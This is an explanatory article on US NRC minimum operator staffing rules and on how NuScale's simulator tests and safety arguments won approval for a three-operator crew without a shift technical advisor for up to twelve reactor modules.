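# Reduced operator staffing for multi-module small reactors and autonomous microreactors

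## How many operators must a US reactor have, and how can a developer ask for fewer?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors in the United States, also examines and licenses each person who operates a commercial power reactor. Federal rules set the minimum number of these operators who must be on site during each shift. The NRC wrote those numbers for large water-cooled reactors, with one or two run from each control room. Several companies now want to build small reactors, in some cases with a dozen run from one room, and others are designing microreactors with about one percent or less of a large reactor's power. These developers say their reactors need far fewer people, and some microreactor developers want nobody on site at all. Whether such staffing is justified depends partly on physics and partly on what evidence a regulator should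 accept that a small crew can handle an emergency.

### Who works in the control room

In normal operation, a reactor operator (RO) mostly monitors temperatures, pressures, water levels and power. The operator also adjusts the reactor when needed, runs scheduled tests of safety equipment, answers alarms, and directs colleagues in the plant who open valves and check pumps by hand. Under section 50.54 of the federal nuclear rules, published in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), only a person with an NRC licence may work the controls. Nobody may operate other equipment that could affect the reactor's power without the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls.

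Under the eCFR definition, a senior reactor operator (SRO) is licensed to work the controls and to direct the licensed activities of operators. One SRO typically supervises the control room, and another is responsible for the whole plant as shift manager.

In an accident, automatic systems usually act first, dropping the control rods into the core to stop the chain reaction within seconds and starting emergency cooling. The crew then checks that these systems worked, starts by hand whatever failed to start, and works through written emergency procedures, with an SRO directing and the ROs acting and reporting back. Someone also has to work out what broke. Meanwhile, many alarms can go off at once, instruments can give conflicting readings, and people outside the control room want information. Most arguments about crew size are about this hour or two, because a crew that seems to have little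 to do on an ordinary night may have too few people to carry out the procedures and diagnose the fault.

The third role, the shift technical advisor (STA), exists because of one such night.

### What Three Mile Island changed

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. An indicator light led the operators to believe the valve had shut. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators throttled them back because they thought the reactor held too much water. Part of the core melted, although the crew had working equipment that could have prevented the damage.

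Until then the NRC had required only an SRO on site or on call and one licensed person at the controls, according to its *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026). After the accident, the agency first required more expertise, then more staff. By 1 January 1980 every plant had to have an STA on duty to advise the shift supervisor. The STA needed an engineering degree or the equivalent and training in how the plant behaves in upsets. This history comes from the NRC staff's safety evaluation, reprinted in the reactor company NuScale Power's *NuScale Control Room Staffing Plan* (2021). A rule of July 1983 then set staffing numbers and gave plants until the start of 1984 to comply.

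The NRC meant the separate STA as a stopgap until better training and emergency procedures improved the whole crew's ability to diagnose a fault. In 1985 it let plants combine the job with one of the SRO positions, and said it preferred that arrangement. But in 1989 the Commission praised the STA for providing an independent assessment, and in 1993 the staff still saw a need for the post at each site. These positions are somewhat at odds, because a combined SRO and STA keeps the engineering knowledge on shift but loses much of the independence, since the adviser is now one of the people running the plant. The NRC never quite settled whether the knowledge or the independence had mattered more, and the question arose again when NuScale proposed a crew with no STA.

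### The staffing rule

The rule has two parts that matter here. Paragraph (k) of section 50.54 requires a licensed operator or senior operator at the controls at all times while the reactor operates. Paragraph (m) adds the post-1979 numbers, in a table that depends on how many reactors ("units") the site has, how many are running, and how many control rooms they share. The eCFR version looks like this, with SROs given first and ROs second:

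| Units operating | One unit | Two units, one control room | Two units, two control rooms | Three units, two control rooms | Three units, three control rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 1 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 3 | 1 + 3 |
| One | 2 + 2 | 2 + 3 | 2 + 3 | 2 + 4 | 2 + 4 |
| Two | – | 2 + 3 | 3 + 4 | 3 + 5 (2 + 4 if the operating units share a control room) | 3 + 5 |
| Three | – | – | – | 3 + 5 | 4 + 6 |

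A single large reactor needs four licensed people on site while it is operating, and two even when it is in cold shutdown. A unit counts as operating in every mode except cold shutdown and refuelling. Paragraph (m) also requires an SRO in the control room whenever a unit is operating, plus one licensed person at the controls for each fuelled unit.

The NRC says the numbers came from studies and investigations that it, the industry and others carried out after the accident. In *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests* (NUREG-1791, 2005), the agency's researchers and contractors inferred from the table a "margin of safety" policy of having enough people to run the plant safely, plus one more in case something happens to one of them. They also listed the table's assumptions, including at most three units per site and two per control room.

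In practice, the legal minimum became the standard crew. A 1990s study for the NRC, summarised in the NRC's *Issue 175*, found that every plant surveyed had written exactly the minimum number of SROs and ROs into its operating conditions. It also found that plant owners did not set their staffing by any systematic process, although methods for doing so existed. The large-reactor numbers have been used for decades, but few if any owners had checked them task by task, so comparisons should be cautious about treating the old table as rigorous and the new proposals as guesswork.

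### The count for twelve modules

NuScale Power designed a plant with up to twelve small reactors, called modules, all run from one control room. The table has no column for such a plant. It covers at most three units, and no column has all three sharing a control room.

The table's nearest entry is for three operating units in two control rooms, which requires eight licensed operators. Michael Johnson, then director of the NRC's Office of New Reactors, used that figure in *Operator Staffing for Small or Multi-Module Nuclear Power Plant Facilities* (SECY-11-0098, 2011) to show the Commissioners how badly the rule fitted the new designs. A lower figure comes from the table's footnote on shared control rooms. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that reviews safety questions for the NRC, wrote in its *NuScale Topical Report* (2021) that the footnote "would suggest"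 two SROs and four ROs for a three-unit plant with a common control room. That wording is rightly tentative, because the footnote belongs to the row for two operating units and, read strictly, covers a three-unit site only when one reactor is down. Neither figure shows how many operators a plant with four or more reactors would need.

The requirement for a licensed person at the controls of each fuelled unit does scale with the number of modules. In the evaluation that NuScale Power reprinted, the NRC staff counted up to twelve operators on that basis. Read literally, the rule requires thirteen, because those twelve are in addition to the SRO who must already be in the control room. Shutting a module down doesn't reduce the number, because the rule covers any module that holds fuel. This assumes that each module counts as a unit, and the NRC has leaned that way. Its *Resolved Policy Issues*,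 a running list of decisions on small reactors, records that the staff preferred to license each module individually.

Twelve modules that each produce 250 megawatts (MW) of heat total 3,000 MW, about the same as one large reactor. The large reactor needs four licensed people on shift, while the twelve modules would need thirteen. Under the NRC's standard review criteria, a plant should employ enough licensed staff for at least five shift rotations, so the modules would need at least 65 licensed people and the large reactor at least 20. NuScale's proposals, first for six operators per shift and later for three, would lower the modules' minimum to 30 and then 15.

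Developers want smaller crews because a rule that counts reactors requires more operators when the same output is split among smaller units. Their case to the NRC, though, was about simplicity, not money. According to Johnson, a 2010 paper from the American Nuclear Society, a professional body, argued that small reactors are simpler to operate because they rely more on passive cooling, on physics that limits the nuclear reaction without intervention, and on automatic control.

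### Why passive cooling gives people more time

Inserting the control rods stops the chain reaction, but the radioactive fragments of split atoms keep heating the fuel as they decay. If nothing removes this *decay heat*, the fuel can eventually overheat and fail, so the urgent question after any shutdown is how much heat there is and where it can go.

An old approximation, the Way–Wigner formula, gives the leftover power P as a share of full power P₀:

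P/P₀ ≈ 0.062 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here t is the time since shutdown and T is how long the reactor had been running, both in seconds. Suppose the reactor had run for a year (T about 31.5 million). One hour after shutdown (t = 3,600), the first term in the bracket is about 0.194 and the second about 0.032, so the heat is roughly 0.062 × 0.162, or 1% of full power. After a day it is slightly under 0.5%. The last column below converts the one-hour figure into the amount of water that this much heat would boil away, assuming the water is already at boiling point in an open tank.

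| Reactor (full thermal power) | Decay heat after one hour | After one day | Water boiled away per hour, at the one-hour rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large reactor, 3,000 MW | 30 MW | about 13 MW | about 48 tonnes |
| Small module, 250 MW | 2.5 MW | about 1.1 MW | about 4 tonnes |
| Microreactor, 5 MW | 50 kW | about 22 kW | about 80 kg |

Traditional large plants remove their 30 MW of heat by pumping water, which requires working pumps, electricity and open valves. If one of those fails, someone has to notice and find another way to remove the heat, possibly within the hour. A passive design is meant to work without pumps, outside power or human action. Water circulates because hot water rises and cold water sinks, and the heat passes through the vessel wall into a pool, or into the surrounding air if the reactor is small enough. Fifty kilowatts is about what twenty electric kettles draw,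 and a metal vessel with enough surface area can release that much heat to moving air without getting dangerously hot.

Decay heat is the same 1% of power in all three rows, but a small reactor sheds it more easily because a small vessel has more surface for each unit of volume. This helps each module separately. The plant as a whole still has as much heat to lose as the large reactor, since twelve modules at 2.5 MW make 30 MW. According to the NRC list, all the modules in NuScale's design share one pool as their final heat sink. The modules are therefore only partly independent, and it is fair to test a crew on an event that affects all twelve at once.

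NRC guidance from 2005 gives two separate arguments for smaller crews. The first is that passive features leave operators more time to act, so a plant could keep fewer people on each shift and call in others before anything irreversible happened. This does not by itself justify having no crew on site. The second is that a plant may need fewer people to control it if automation can return it to normal, or shut it down safely, without anyone acting. This second argument holds only if the automation works correctly, whereas the extra time from passive features lets people recover from a mistake by either an operator or the automation.

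Neither argument has much bearing on the ordinary workload of a multi-module plant. Twelve reactors produce twelve sets of alarms and tests no matter how gently each one cools, and on a given day one may be starting up while another refuels. Johnson ranked this high among the NRC staff's concerns. The tasks might be new, and there was almost no operating experience to draw on. A site might also begin with one module and add up to eleven more while the first ones ran, so the right crew size would keep changing.

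### How a developer asks for fewer

A developer can ask for fewer operators under section 50.12 of the same rules, which lets the NRC exempt a particular applicant from a particular requirement. The eCFR text sets two tests. First, the exemption must be lawful, pose no undue risk to public health and safety, and be consistent with the common defence and security. Second, there must be "special circumstances", of which the rule lists six. The one that fits staffing most naturally is that applying the rule would not serve its underlying purpose, or is not necessary to achieve it. A developer can argue that the purpose of the table is to ensure a crew able to handle the plant, and that this plant does not need thirteen people. Another circumstance is that compliance would cost much more than the NRC contemplated when it adopted the rule. That would satisfy only the second test, and the applicant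 would still have to show that the smaller crew was safe.

In 2011 the NRC had to choose between granting exemptions from its staffing rule and rewriting the rule. An internal working group worried about making every small reactor a special case and recommended revising section 50.54(m). SECY-11-0098 instead called for the staff to handle a limited number of exemption requests first, learn from them what good evidence looked like, and then propose a new rule. Johnson conceded that each request would probably be unique and that the reviews would be hard. The plan was reasonable when nobody had yet submitted a design, although the first applicant would have to find out what the NRC would accept by applying. A general replacement for the rule came only with Part 53, the NRC's newer licensing framework, under which applicants propose their own crews.

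NRC reviewers use three guidance documents to judge a request for fewer operators. The guidance is not legally binding, so an applicant may justify its request in another way.

- **NUREG-0800, Chapter 18**, is the human-factors chapter of the agency's general manual for reviewing reactor applications. A 2016 attachment gives a method for finding the conditions that load a crew most heavily and analysing the workload in them.
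- **NUREG-0711** covers the applicant's whole human-factors programme in twelve elements, from the review of past operating experience to monitoring how people perform once the plant is running. Staffing is one of the twelve.
- **NUREG-1791** deals with staffing exemptions alone, in eleven steps.

The eleven steps build on one another. The applicant first states exactly which requirements it wants an exemption from and defines any familiar term it uses in a new way, such as "control room" or "operator". It describes its concept of operations, meaning who does what, with which displays, and how work passes between people and automatic systems. It then picks the operating conditions to analyse and looks for lessons from similar plants or other industries. Next it lists the functions that keep the plant safe and assigns each one to a person, a machine or both.

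The applicant then does a **task analysis**, which Johnson called critical to the review. The applicant breaks each human function into tasks and works out what alarm or reading triggers each one, what information the person needs, how long the person has and how long the task takes. The analysis also rates the load on eyes, ears, hands and attention, and notes which tasks can overlap. Suppose two tasks arise at the same moment. The first takes four minutes and must be finished within ten, and the second takes five minutes and must be finished within eight. One operator doing them in turn needs nine minutes, and can meet both deadlines only by doing the second task first.

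An operator who starts with the second task finishes it at five minutes and the first at nine, within both limits, but starting with the first task means finishing the second a minute late. A reviewer would want to know that one person can meet both limits only by choosing the right order under pressure.

The NRC lets the applicant concentrate its analysis on **the hardest conditions** for the crew instead of covering every possible situation, provided it explains what it left out. The sample should include start-ups and shutdowns, failed instruments and displays, accidents, and rarer events, drawn from the applicant's own risk analysis, that go beyond those the plant must be shown to withstand. It should also cover fatigue, high workload, and problems that no procedure quite fits. The reasoning is that a crew that can manage these conditions can also manage easier ones. That holds only if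 the applicant has found the hard cases, and for a first-of-a-kind plant it must rely more on analysis than on experience to find them.

The applicant uses the tasks to write job descriptions and a staffing plan, then has to show that the plan works. The NRC describes this validation as the most important step. The evidence can come from operating experience, computer models of human performance, or real people in a simulator. A new design has little operating experience, and the models often rest on limited data, according to the guidance, so applicants tend to rely mainly on the simulator. Observers record how long actions take, how accurate they are and which ones the crew omits. They also measure *situation awareness*, a person's grasp of what has happened, what is happening and what comes next, and workload, which counts against a plan if it is too low or too high. Sample pass marks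 in the guidance include starting a given task within 60 seconds of an event, or running no more than 10 percent over the expected time. But the applicant picks the scenarios, measures and pass marks, and the reviewer judges whether they are reasonable.

A developer can do most of this before it has a customer by submitting a topical report, which asks the NRC to approve a piece of reasoning for later use. NuScale did this for its three-operator crew. The company that later applies to build or run a plant must still request the exemption. If the plan drops the shift technical advisor, that company also needs an exemption from the rule requiring a training programme for the post.

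To approve a smaller crew, reviewers must find that it protects the public at a level "comparable" to compliance with the existing rule. The closing checklist in the NRC guidance is slightly stricter and requires at least the same level of assurance. This comparison makes sense for a proposal to drop one operator at a single large reactor, but it is harder to make for twelve modules. Compliance would then mean thirteen people in one control room, an arrangement nobody has ever used, and the NRC has no measured level of safety for such a crew. Reviewers can still check whether the proposed crew does the necessary work in time under the worst conditions considered.

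## What did NuScale's simulator tests measure, and what did they find?

NuScale Power tested reduced staffing twice in a control room simulator, with a crew of six running twelve modules in August 2016 and a crew of three in May 2019. Both times, two crews worked separately through the same three scenarios, for a total of six runs per test.

The simulator has the same physical layout as the planned control room, apart from the ceiling height, the movable furniture and two large columns in the building that houses it. Its software models all twelve modules and the systems they share, so a fault in a shared system affects every module connected to it. Because nobody had built a NuScale plant, engineers couldn't compare the simulator with a real one. According to NuScale's *Revised Staffing Plan Validation Test Report* (2020), they instead confirmed that simulated readings moved in the direction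 and followed the trend they expected from the design. Each simulated module produced 50 megawatts of electricity, but by the time the NRC reviewed the 2019 results, NuScale was planning a 60-megawatt version.

| | Six-operator test | Three-operator test |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 2016 | 20–22 May 2019 |
| Senior staff | Shift manager, control room supervisor, shift technical advisor | One supervisor, also acting as shift manager |
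| Reactor operators | Three | Two |
| Participants | Former licensed operators who had worked at NuScale | Members of NuScale's 2018 test crews, with mixed experience |
| NRC staff | Observed one of the two weeks | Watched video recordings in August 2020 |

### Six operators in 2016

The six-person crew was a starting assumption that the test was meant to check. According to the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering*, a chapter of the agency's final safety evaluation of the design, NuScale took the three senior roles from existing plants, where it considered the arrangement very effective. An earlier edition of the chapter adds that NuScale relied on the usual case for small reactors, that they are simpler to run, and on the small number of operator actions needed for safety.

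Before the test, the NRC decided that it needed to audit NuScale's procedures and scenarios, and it did so in May 2016. The audit gave the agency a chance to object to an easy test before seeing the results.

All the participants had been licensed operators at other nuclear plants and had worked at NuScale, for example analysing operator tasks or running the company's test facility. This background allowed NuScale to shorten their training. The company still trained them on the new plant and its displays so that any high workload ratings would reflect the work rather than unfamiliarity with the controls.

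NuScale Power built each scenario around one kind of trouble:

- **Adding water to containment.** Several safety systems had failed on one module, and the crew had to add water to its containment, the steel vessel around the reactor vessel, to prevent core damage or a large release of radioactivity. In the most demanding case in the plant's risk analysis, operators had about 90 minutes from the start of the event.
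- **Several modules at once.** Faults of this kind include the failure of a shared system or the loss of outside power.
- **Widespread failure of automation.** The worst case was losing the digital systems that control the plant in normal running. NuScale's own control-system designers did not think this credible, given the backups, but the company used it because it would cover many smaller failures.

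Adding water to containment is one of only two **important human actions** in the design, meaning actions identified in the risk analysis as important to safety. The other is adding water to the reactor vessel. Both apply to rare events in which several safety systems fail together. The safety analysis relies on no operator action for the accidents that the plant must be shown to withstand.

Both crews met every pass mark in all three scenarios. In one example that NRC staff who watched gave, an event raised one module's reactor power and electrical output, and the operators noticed within seconds of the change appearing on the displays. They then used other readings to confirm what was happening.

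The two crews got water into the module after 12 and 14 minutes. The time available to them is less clear. NuScale's staffing report gives 90 minutes, but a table in the same report allows 56 minutes, and the NRC's final evaluation puts the tightest limits for the two important actions at about 30 minutes. NuScale explained some apparent inconsistencies to the NRC in 2018, but the explanation does not appear in the public version. The crews would have passed under any of these limits, because an important action could take up to 75 percent of the available time, which is 22.5 minutes with a 30-minute limit.

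### Who took the three-operator test

Between the two staffing tests, NuScale ran a broader trial of how its displays, procedures and operators worked together. According to Nuclear Plant Journal (2019), the trial used three crews of six, and each crew had 36 simulator sessions before 12 evaluated scenarios. After reviewing these results and those from 2016, NuScale decided to try three operators.

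NuScale drew the six participants for 2019 from these earlier crews. It first took the three who worked for the company and were available, then two outsiders who lived nearby. It chose the sixth from the few who remained, partly to widen the mix of ages and skills. The group included people with experience at commercial plants or in the nuclear navy, and people who had never operated a nuclear plant. NuScale told the NRC that it did not consider how well anyone had done in the earlier trial. None of the six had worked on the scenarios or the control room design.

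By then they had completed 260 hours of classroom training and 120 hours in the simulator, about nine and a half working weeks, with four quizzes and three simulator exams. Before the 2019 test they had a refresher of 4 hours in the classroom and 30 in the simulator. It covered changes to the displays and included a list of the timed actions that operators were assumed to take. So the participants knew which actions could have a time limit, as real operators would, but not when one would come up.

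NRC staff compared the final 30 hours of practice sessions with the test and found that only 3 of the 20 test events had appeared in those sessions. The comparison left out the much longer training that came before, but it is still decent evidence that NuScale did not rehearse the crews in the test scenarios.

NuScale also tried to keep the scenarios secret. It stored the files on one computer outside the shared network, printed copies only the day before each run and locked them away. One crew ran a scenario in the morning and the other ran it that afternoon, which left little time for details to reach the second crew.

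### How NuScale built the 2019 scenarios

NuScale could not reuse the 2016 scenarios for the official test because it had circulated them internally and sent them to the NRC, so it wrote three new ones by the same method.

The scenario writers used a computer program to pick tasks at random from a list of high-workload tasks in the task analysis. They shaped the selection around the same three themes as in 2016: important human actions, events on several modules, and failures of automation. They then compared the result with the NRC's list of conditions worth testing, aiming to cover 70 percent of it across the three scenarios together. Random selection makes it harder to choose convenient tasks, although NuScale's staff had drawn up the task list and decided how to combine the tasks.

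They also sorted the tasks by whether a crew could postpone them. A *primary* task is one the crew must do to deal with the event, and a *dependent* task supports a primary one. An *independent* task is unrelated to the event, so the supervisor may postpone it when the crew is busy. A task's category can depend on the situation. For example, noticing that a safety function has degraded is primary if someone must act on it, but may be independent if nobody has to. Including independent tasks makes the test more realistic, because an emergency at a real plant interrupts other work.

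NuScale reused the time limits from the 2018 trial. Three members of its design staff, all former licensed operators, then ran each scenario in real time as a pilot.

The NRC's evaluation, reprinted by NuScale Power, describes the three finished scenarios in general terms:

- **Scenario 1** led to core damage in one module, which NuScale intended partly as a way of putting the crew under stress.
- **Scenario 2** involved a different event with severe consequences for one module, taken from the risk analysis for low power and shutdown. Other events on a second module added to the load.
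- **Scenario 3** affected all the modules at once, and the crew had to shut them down by hand. Nothing forced them to hurry, but working through the shutdown procedure for module after module took a large number of separate actions.

NuScale then added automation failures to these scenarios. NRC staff judged that the crews had to handle about as many simultaneous events as in 2016, with half as many people.

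NuScale assumed that four unlicensed operators were on duty alongside the three licensed operators, and simulator staff played the part of colleagues elsewhere in the plant. It also assumed that an unlicensed operator would handle communication with outside agencies in an emergency, that a separate team would direct refuelling, and that the crew would not have to serve as the fire brigade. NuScale tracked how the crew used the unlicensed operators but did not evaluate those operators' work. All three licensed operators stayed in the control room throughout every run, though the staffing plan allows one of them to be elsewhere on the site.

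### What counted as a pass

The pass criteria covered what the crew did and how quickly. The crew had to finish the important human actions within a set share of the available time, and other tasks had their own limits. The supervisor also had 15 minutes from the start of a fault to declare an emergency if the event called for one. NuScale took that limit from existing plants, which have to warn off-site authorities, and expected its own plants to have a looser limit or none.

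NuScale used workload and awareness as diagnostic measures. After a bad score, it would question the operators and look at what had happened, but the crew would not fail on that score alone.

NuScale measured **workload** with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire in which operators rated six aspects of their work, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. The index combines these ratings into a score from 0 to 100. NuScale weighted some aspects more than others in 2016 but weighted all six equally in 2019.

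The tests measured **situation awareness** with written questions, which operators answered partway through each scenario and again at the end. The questions covered the state of the plant, where important readings were heading, what the crew should do next and who was responsible for it.

Four observers from operations and human-factors staff watched each run. For the 2019 test, NuScale added the role of independent observer, filled by someone who had no part in designing the control room. After each run, the crew discussed in a quiet conference room how the design, procedures, automation and training had affected their work as a team of three.

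### One scenario, as far as the public record goes

The most detailed public account covers the scenario that ended in core damage. This scenario appears to be the one that tested an important human action, since NuScale designed the other two around events on several modules.

The crew started with a shift handover that described the plant's condition. The test leader worked from a guide that set out the starting conditions, the cues to give, how the plant should respond and what had to happen before the next event could begin.

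One module began losing reactor coolant. NuScale's control room displays show which safety function is in trouble and link to the procedure for it, so the crew can respond without first diagnosing the fault. The operators had to inject more water into the module. Meanwhile, the supervisor had to direct them, keep track of the other eleven modules and decide whether to declare an emergency.

Despite the injection, readings began to show damage to the cladding, the metal tubes that hold the fuel. NuScale had written the scenario so that nothing the crew did could prevent this. NRC guidance recommends that some test scenarios end badly, since crews that always succeed may come to expect success. A crew could therefore pass even if the core was damaged, as long as it took the right actions in time.

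In the public version, NuScale blacked out the detailed list of events in each scenario, the automation failures, and the table showing the time limit for every task and how long each crew took. It also withheld the participants' biographies, the questionnaires and the descriptions of problems the test uncovered. Carrie Fosaaen, NuScale's director of regulatory affairs, said in an affidavit that competitors could otherwise use the work without paying for it. The NRC received the complete version, so its staff could check the individual times, but outside readers have to rely on the agency's summary of them.

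NuScale blacked out the average awareness score and the 70 percent target in the test report but published both in its staffing report a few months later.

### What the three-operator crews did

Both crews completed every timed task within its limit. One administrative task with no deadline went unfinished in one run of Scenario 3. Both crews had put it aside when a module needed attention. NRC staff thought this reasonable, and supervisors are supposed to defer independent tasks in that situation.

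NuScale's observers recorded some minor errors, mostly in communication and paperwork. Nobody operated the wrong equipment. The company also logged an undisclosed number of problems with displays, procedures and working practices, and classed none as a threat to safety.

The workload scores were low:

| Role | Average workload (0–100) | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor operator 1 | 21 | 15 | 28 |
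| Reactor operator 2 | 13 | 10 | 15 |
| Supervisor and shift manager | 18 | 11 | 25 |

The first reactor operator reported the heaviest workload, even though the supervisor had taken over the shift manager's job and the crew had no shift technical advisor. The second reactor operator's scores were very low for scenarios meant to challenge the crew. This might be because the three-person crew had spare capacity or because the scenarios put little pressure on that position, and the averages alone are not enough to tell which.

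The highest single score was 80, from a supervisor in the scenario that the crew could not win. Both supervisors said they found the situation very stressful, while the two reactor operators' scores stayed relatively low. According to the NRC, the 80 was a rating for frustration, one of the six parts of the questionnaire. It is therefore not directly comparable with the averages in the table. A low average can conceal considerable strain of one kind. Someone who rated frustration at 80 and the other five parts at 15 each would have a combined score of only about 26.

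Awareness scores ranged from 90 to 100 percent and averaged 97 percent, and no person or position scored noticeably worse than the rest. The NRC found that awareness stayed high even when workload peaked. This matters because a crew can feel comfortable while misunderstanding the plant, as happened at Three Mile Island.

In recordings of some runs, NRC staff saw the supervisor spending a lot of time on the telephone while both reactor operators were busy with procedures, a strain that the averages do not show. The staff warned that with several modules in trouble, a supervisor would have to limit such calls to stay in command of the control room. In the six-person crew, a separate shift manager could have taken some of the calls. NuScale responded by writing the unlicensed communicator and its other staffing assumptions into the plan, so a plant owner who changes them must first assess the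 effect on the crew's workload.

### The 2016 scenarios with half the crew

The results above do not directly compare three operators with six, because the two tests used different scenarios. A readiness check before the 2019 test offers a closer comparison, because both three-person crews ran the original 2016 scenarios. NuScale held the check mainly to rehearse data collection and make sure the participants were ready. It ran the scenarios as it had in 2016, except that it updated some handouts and had no observation team.

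The clearest comparison is the time each crew took to get water into the module:

| Crew | Minutes taken | Share of the 56 minutes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Six operators, first crew | 12 | 21% |
| Six operators, second crew | 14 | 25% |
| Three operators, first crew | 10 | 18% |
| Three operators, second crew | 15 | 27% |

Crews of six averaged 13 minutes and crews of three averaged 12.5, but this task should not depend much on crew size. NuScale told the NRC that one operator can do it from the control room and that more people would not improve the chances of success. The times show that the smaller crews recognised the problem and acted on it promptly, but they are weaker evidence of how those crews would manage many jobs at once.

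The other measures are more relevant to that question. The three-person crews finished every measured task in all three scenarios within the time available, sometimes faster than the six-person crews had. However, NuScale did not collect every task time. Awareness scores averaged 93 percent in both years. Workload ratings were also similar, except that one operator in 2016 consistently gave higher ratings than everyone else.

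The 2019 participants had been through the long 2018 training programme, and NuScale had improved the displays and procedures since then. Either could have offset some of the effect of having three fewer people in the crew. The participants might also have seen the scenarios beforehand, since the files were on a company drive and three of the six worked for NuScale. NuScale said it was clear from watching the crews that they had not, and the NRC agreed that they were unlikely to have done so. NuScale did not count the 2019 check as part of the official test, but the NRC accepted it as additional evidence for the smaller crew.

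## Why did the NRC accept three operators for twelve modules?

On 26 May 2021, NRC staff agreed that three licensed operators, with no shift technical advisor, were enough to run up to twelve NuScale modules. The staff relied partly on simulator tests, but most of the argument in their safety evaluation, which NuScale (2021) published with the approved plan, is about how little the operators need to do in an accident.

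The plan requires two SROs and one RO. One SRO is both control room supervisor and shift manager, and the other fills one of the two reactor operator positions. Whenever any module holds fuel, an SRO must be in the control room and a second licensed person must be at the controls, but the third can be anywhere on the site. If someone is unexpectedly absent, the crew may drop below three for up to two hours while the plant finds a replacement. Moving fuel or a fueled module requires an additional senior operator who supervises that job and has no other duties.

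### The argument in six premises

The staff did not number their reasons, but the argument has six main premises:

1. No accident or upset that the plant must be shown to withstand requires an operator to act.
2. Only two human actions are important in the rarer events beyond that set. Both are simple and easy to recognise, and one operator can do either from the control room.
3. The crew has ample time to act and to call for help.
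4. The displays track each module's safety functions and link to the procedures for restoring them.
5. The operators' training covers the relevant engineering and how to limit damage to the core.
6. Crews of three passed simulator tests under very demanding conditions.

The staff concluded that there was "reasonable assurance" that three operators could run the plant safely.

The most important premise is that the safety analysis requires no operator actions. At a plant whose safety analysis relies on operators, the crew must be large enough to do everything the analysis assumes, by each deadline. In NuScale's design, automatic systems put each module in a safe state for at least 72 hours, even with some equipment failures, according to the NRC's *Elimination of the Shift Technical Advisor for the NuScale Design* (2021). The NRC staff also expected less stress in a crew that knew a missed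 deadline would not have terrible consequences. The premise addresses the risk of a crew doing too little better than the risk of it doing the wrong thing, as happened at Three Mile Island.

**Simple actions.** The two operator actions both involve adding water to a module. NuScale told the NRC that the most important thing was that one operator could do them, then that they could be done from the control room, and then that they were few and had clear cues. It said that which actions they were did not matter. If an action needed two people, or sent someone out into the plant, a single module could occupy most of the crew.

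The staff used the same premise to address the fact that all three operators had stayed in the control room during the tests. They reasoned that if the third operator was elsewhere on site, the other two could still perform either action, and the supervisor could leave some of the emergency planning work until the third returned. This reasoning is convincing for the two actions but less so for trouble on several modules at once, which NuScale never tested with one operator away.

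With enough time, a small crew can postpone tasks, correct a mistake or telephone an engineer. The crew has 72 hours in the events that the plant must withstand. In the rare events that call for an important human action, NuScale says the crew has about 90 minutes in the tightest case, though the other published limits are shorter. That is enough for a simple action that the test crews completed with time to spare, but it leaves much less time to reach an off-duty engineer, explain the problem and get useful advice.

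**Displays and training.** The displays do some of the checking that operators would otherwise have to do. If the main displays fail, operators can use a separate safety display, which has two independent sets of sensors and panels for each module. The staffing case also assumes suitable training, but the NRC staff had no training programme to review because nobody owned a NuScale plant. They relied on existing regulations to ensure that a future owner would have a suitable one.

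The number three comes from the tests. If one person can do everything important, the staff's other premises might support a crew of two almost as well. NuScale tested crews of six and three, so the evaluation supports the conclusion that three are enough, but not that two would be too few. The staff also reasoned that crews who had coped with events worse than those the plant must withstand could cope with milder ones. That follows when the milder event simply gives the crew less to do, but not necessarily when it is more confusing.

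### What happens if the design changes

The approval has **conditions of applicability**, which a future plant must meet before its owner can rely on the plan. They turn most of the premises into requirements:

- The safety analysis relies on no operator action in any design-basis event.
- There are two important human actions, which one licensed operator can easily recognise and complete from the control room.
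- The control room keeps its safety-function displays, ranked alarms, computer-based alarm procedures and trend displays for every module.
- Operator training covers the listed engineering and plant-specific topics.

If an applicant changes any of the staffing assumptions behind the tests, for example by making the control room crew serve as the fire brigade, it must also assess the effect on workload.

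These conditions were useful almost immediately, because NuScale was already planning its more powerful 60 MW module. The staff did not know whether the extra power would change the accident analyses, which might reveal new actions that operators had to take, so they relied on the conditions. The three-operator plan would apply to the more powerful design if it still met them. Otherwise, the applicant would need further analysis to show that a fourth operator was unnecessary.

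This was a sensible way to approve staffing for a design that was still changing. However, none of the conditions sets a minimum time for the important human actions. If a more powerful module left operators 20 minutes instead of about 90, the actions could still be simple, obvious and possible for one person, so the design could meet the conditions with much less margin. NRC reviewers would probably notice the smaller margin in the plant's risk analysis, but the staffing conditions would not require them to reconsider the staffing level.

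### Removing the shift technical advisor

In the six-person crew, NuScale had given the STA 32 tasks. When it reviewed the list for the smaller crew, it broke some tasks into parts, which added five, and deleted ten. Of those ten, five duplicated other people's work, two duplicated other STA tasks, and three were no longer needed. That left 27:

| Kind of task | Number | Who took them over | Why NuScale thought this manageable |
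|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | 17 | Control room supervisor | The supervisor already had the same tasks |
| Emergency plan | 8 | Shift manager | The emergency response organisation would help |
| Administrative notices | 2 | Shift manager | The crew could delay or skip them |

In a crew of three, the supervisor is also the shift manager, so one person formally takes on all 27. In practice, the crew shared the work more evenly. In the test recordings, NRC staff saw the second reactor operator checking safety functions, and they judged that the second SRO had time to advise the supervisor.

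NuScale called the 17 oversight tasks redundant because the supervisor was already doing them. But much of the reason for having an STA was to have a second person check the same things in case the first missed something. Giving the tasks to the supervisor alone adds little work, but it removes the second check unless someone else does it.

NuScale began its case for dropping the STA with NRC guidance from 1980, which allowed this once operators were better qualified and control rooms had improved. The NRC never defined how much improvement would be enough. Its staff accepted that training had improved greatly since Three Mile Island, with more engineering, more simulator practice and training on core damage, but said that this alone did not justify removing the STA. They did not explain why in detail. A possible reason is that operators at existing plants had also received the improved training,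 yet, as the NRC noted, every operating power reactor in the country still had an STA on shift.

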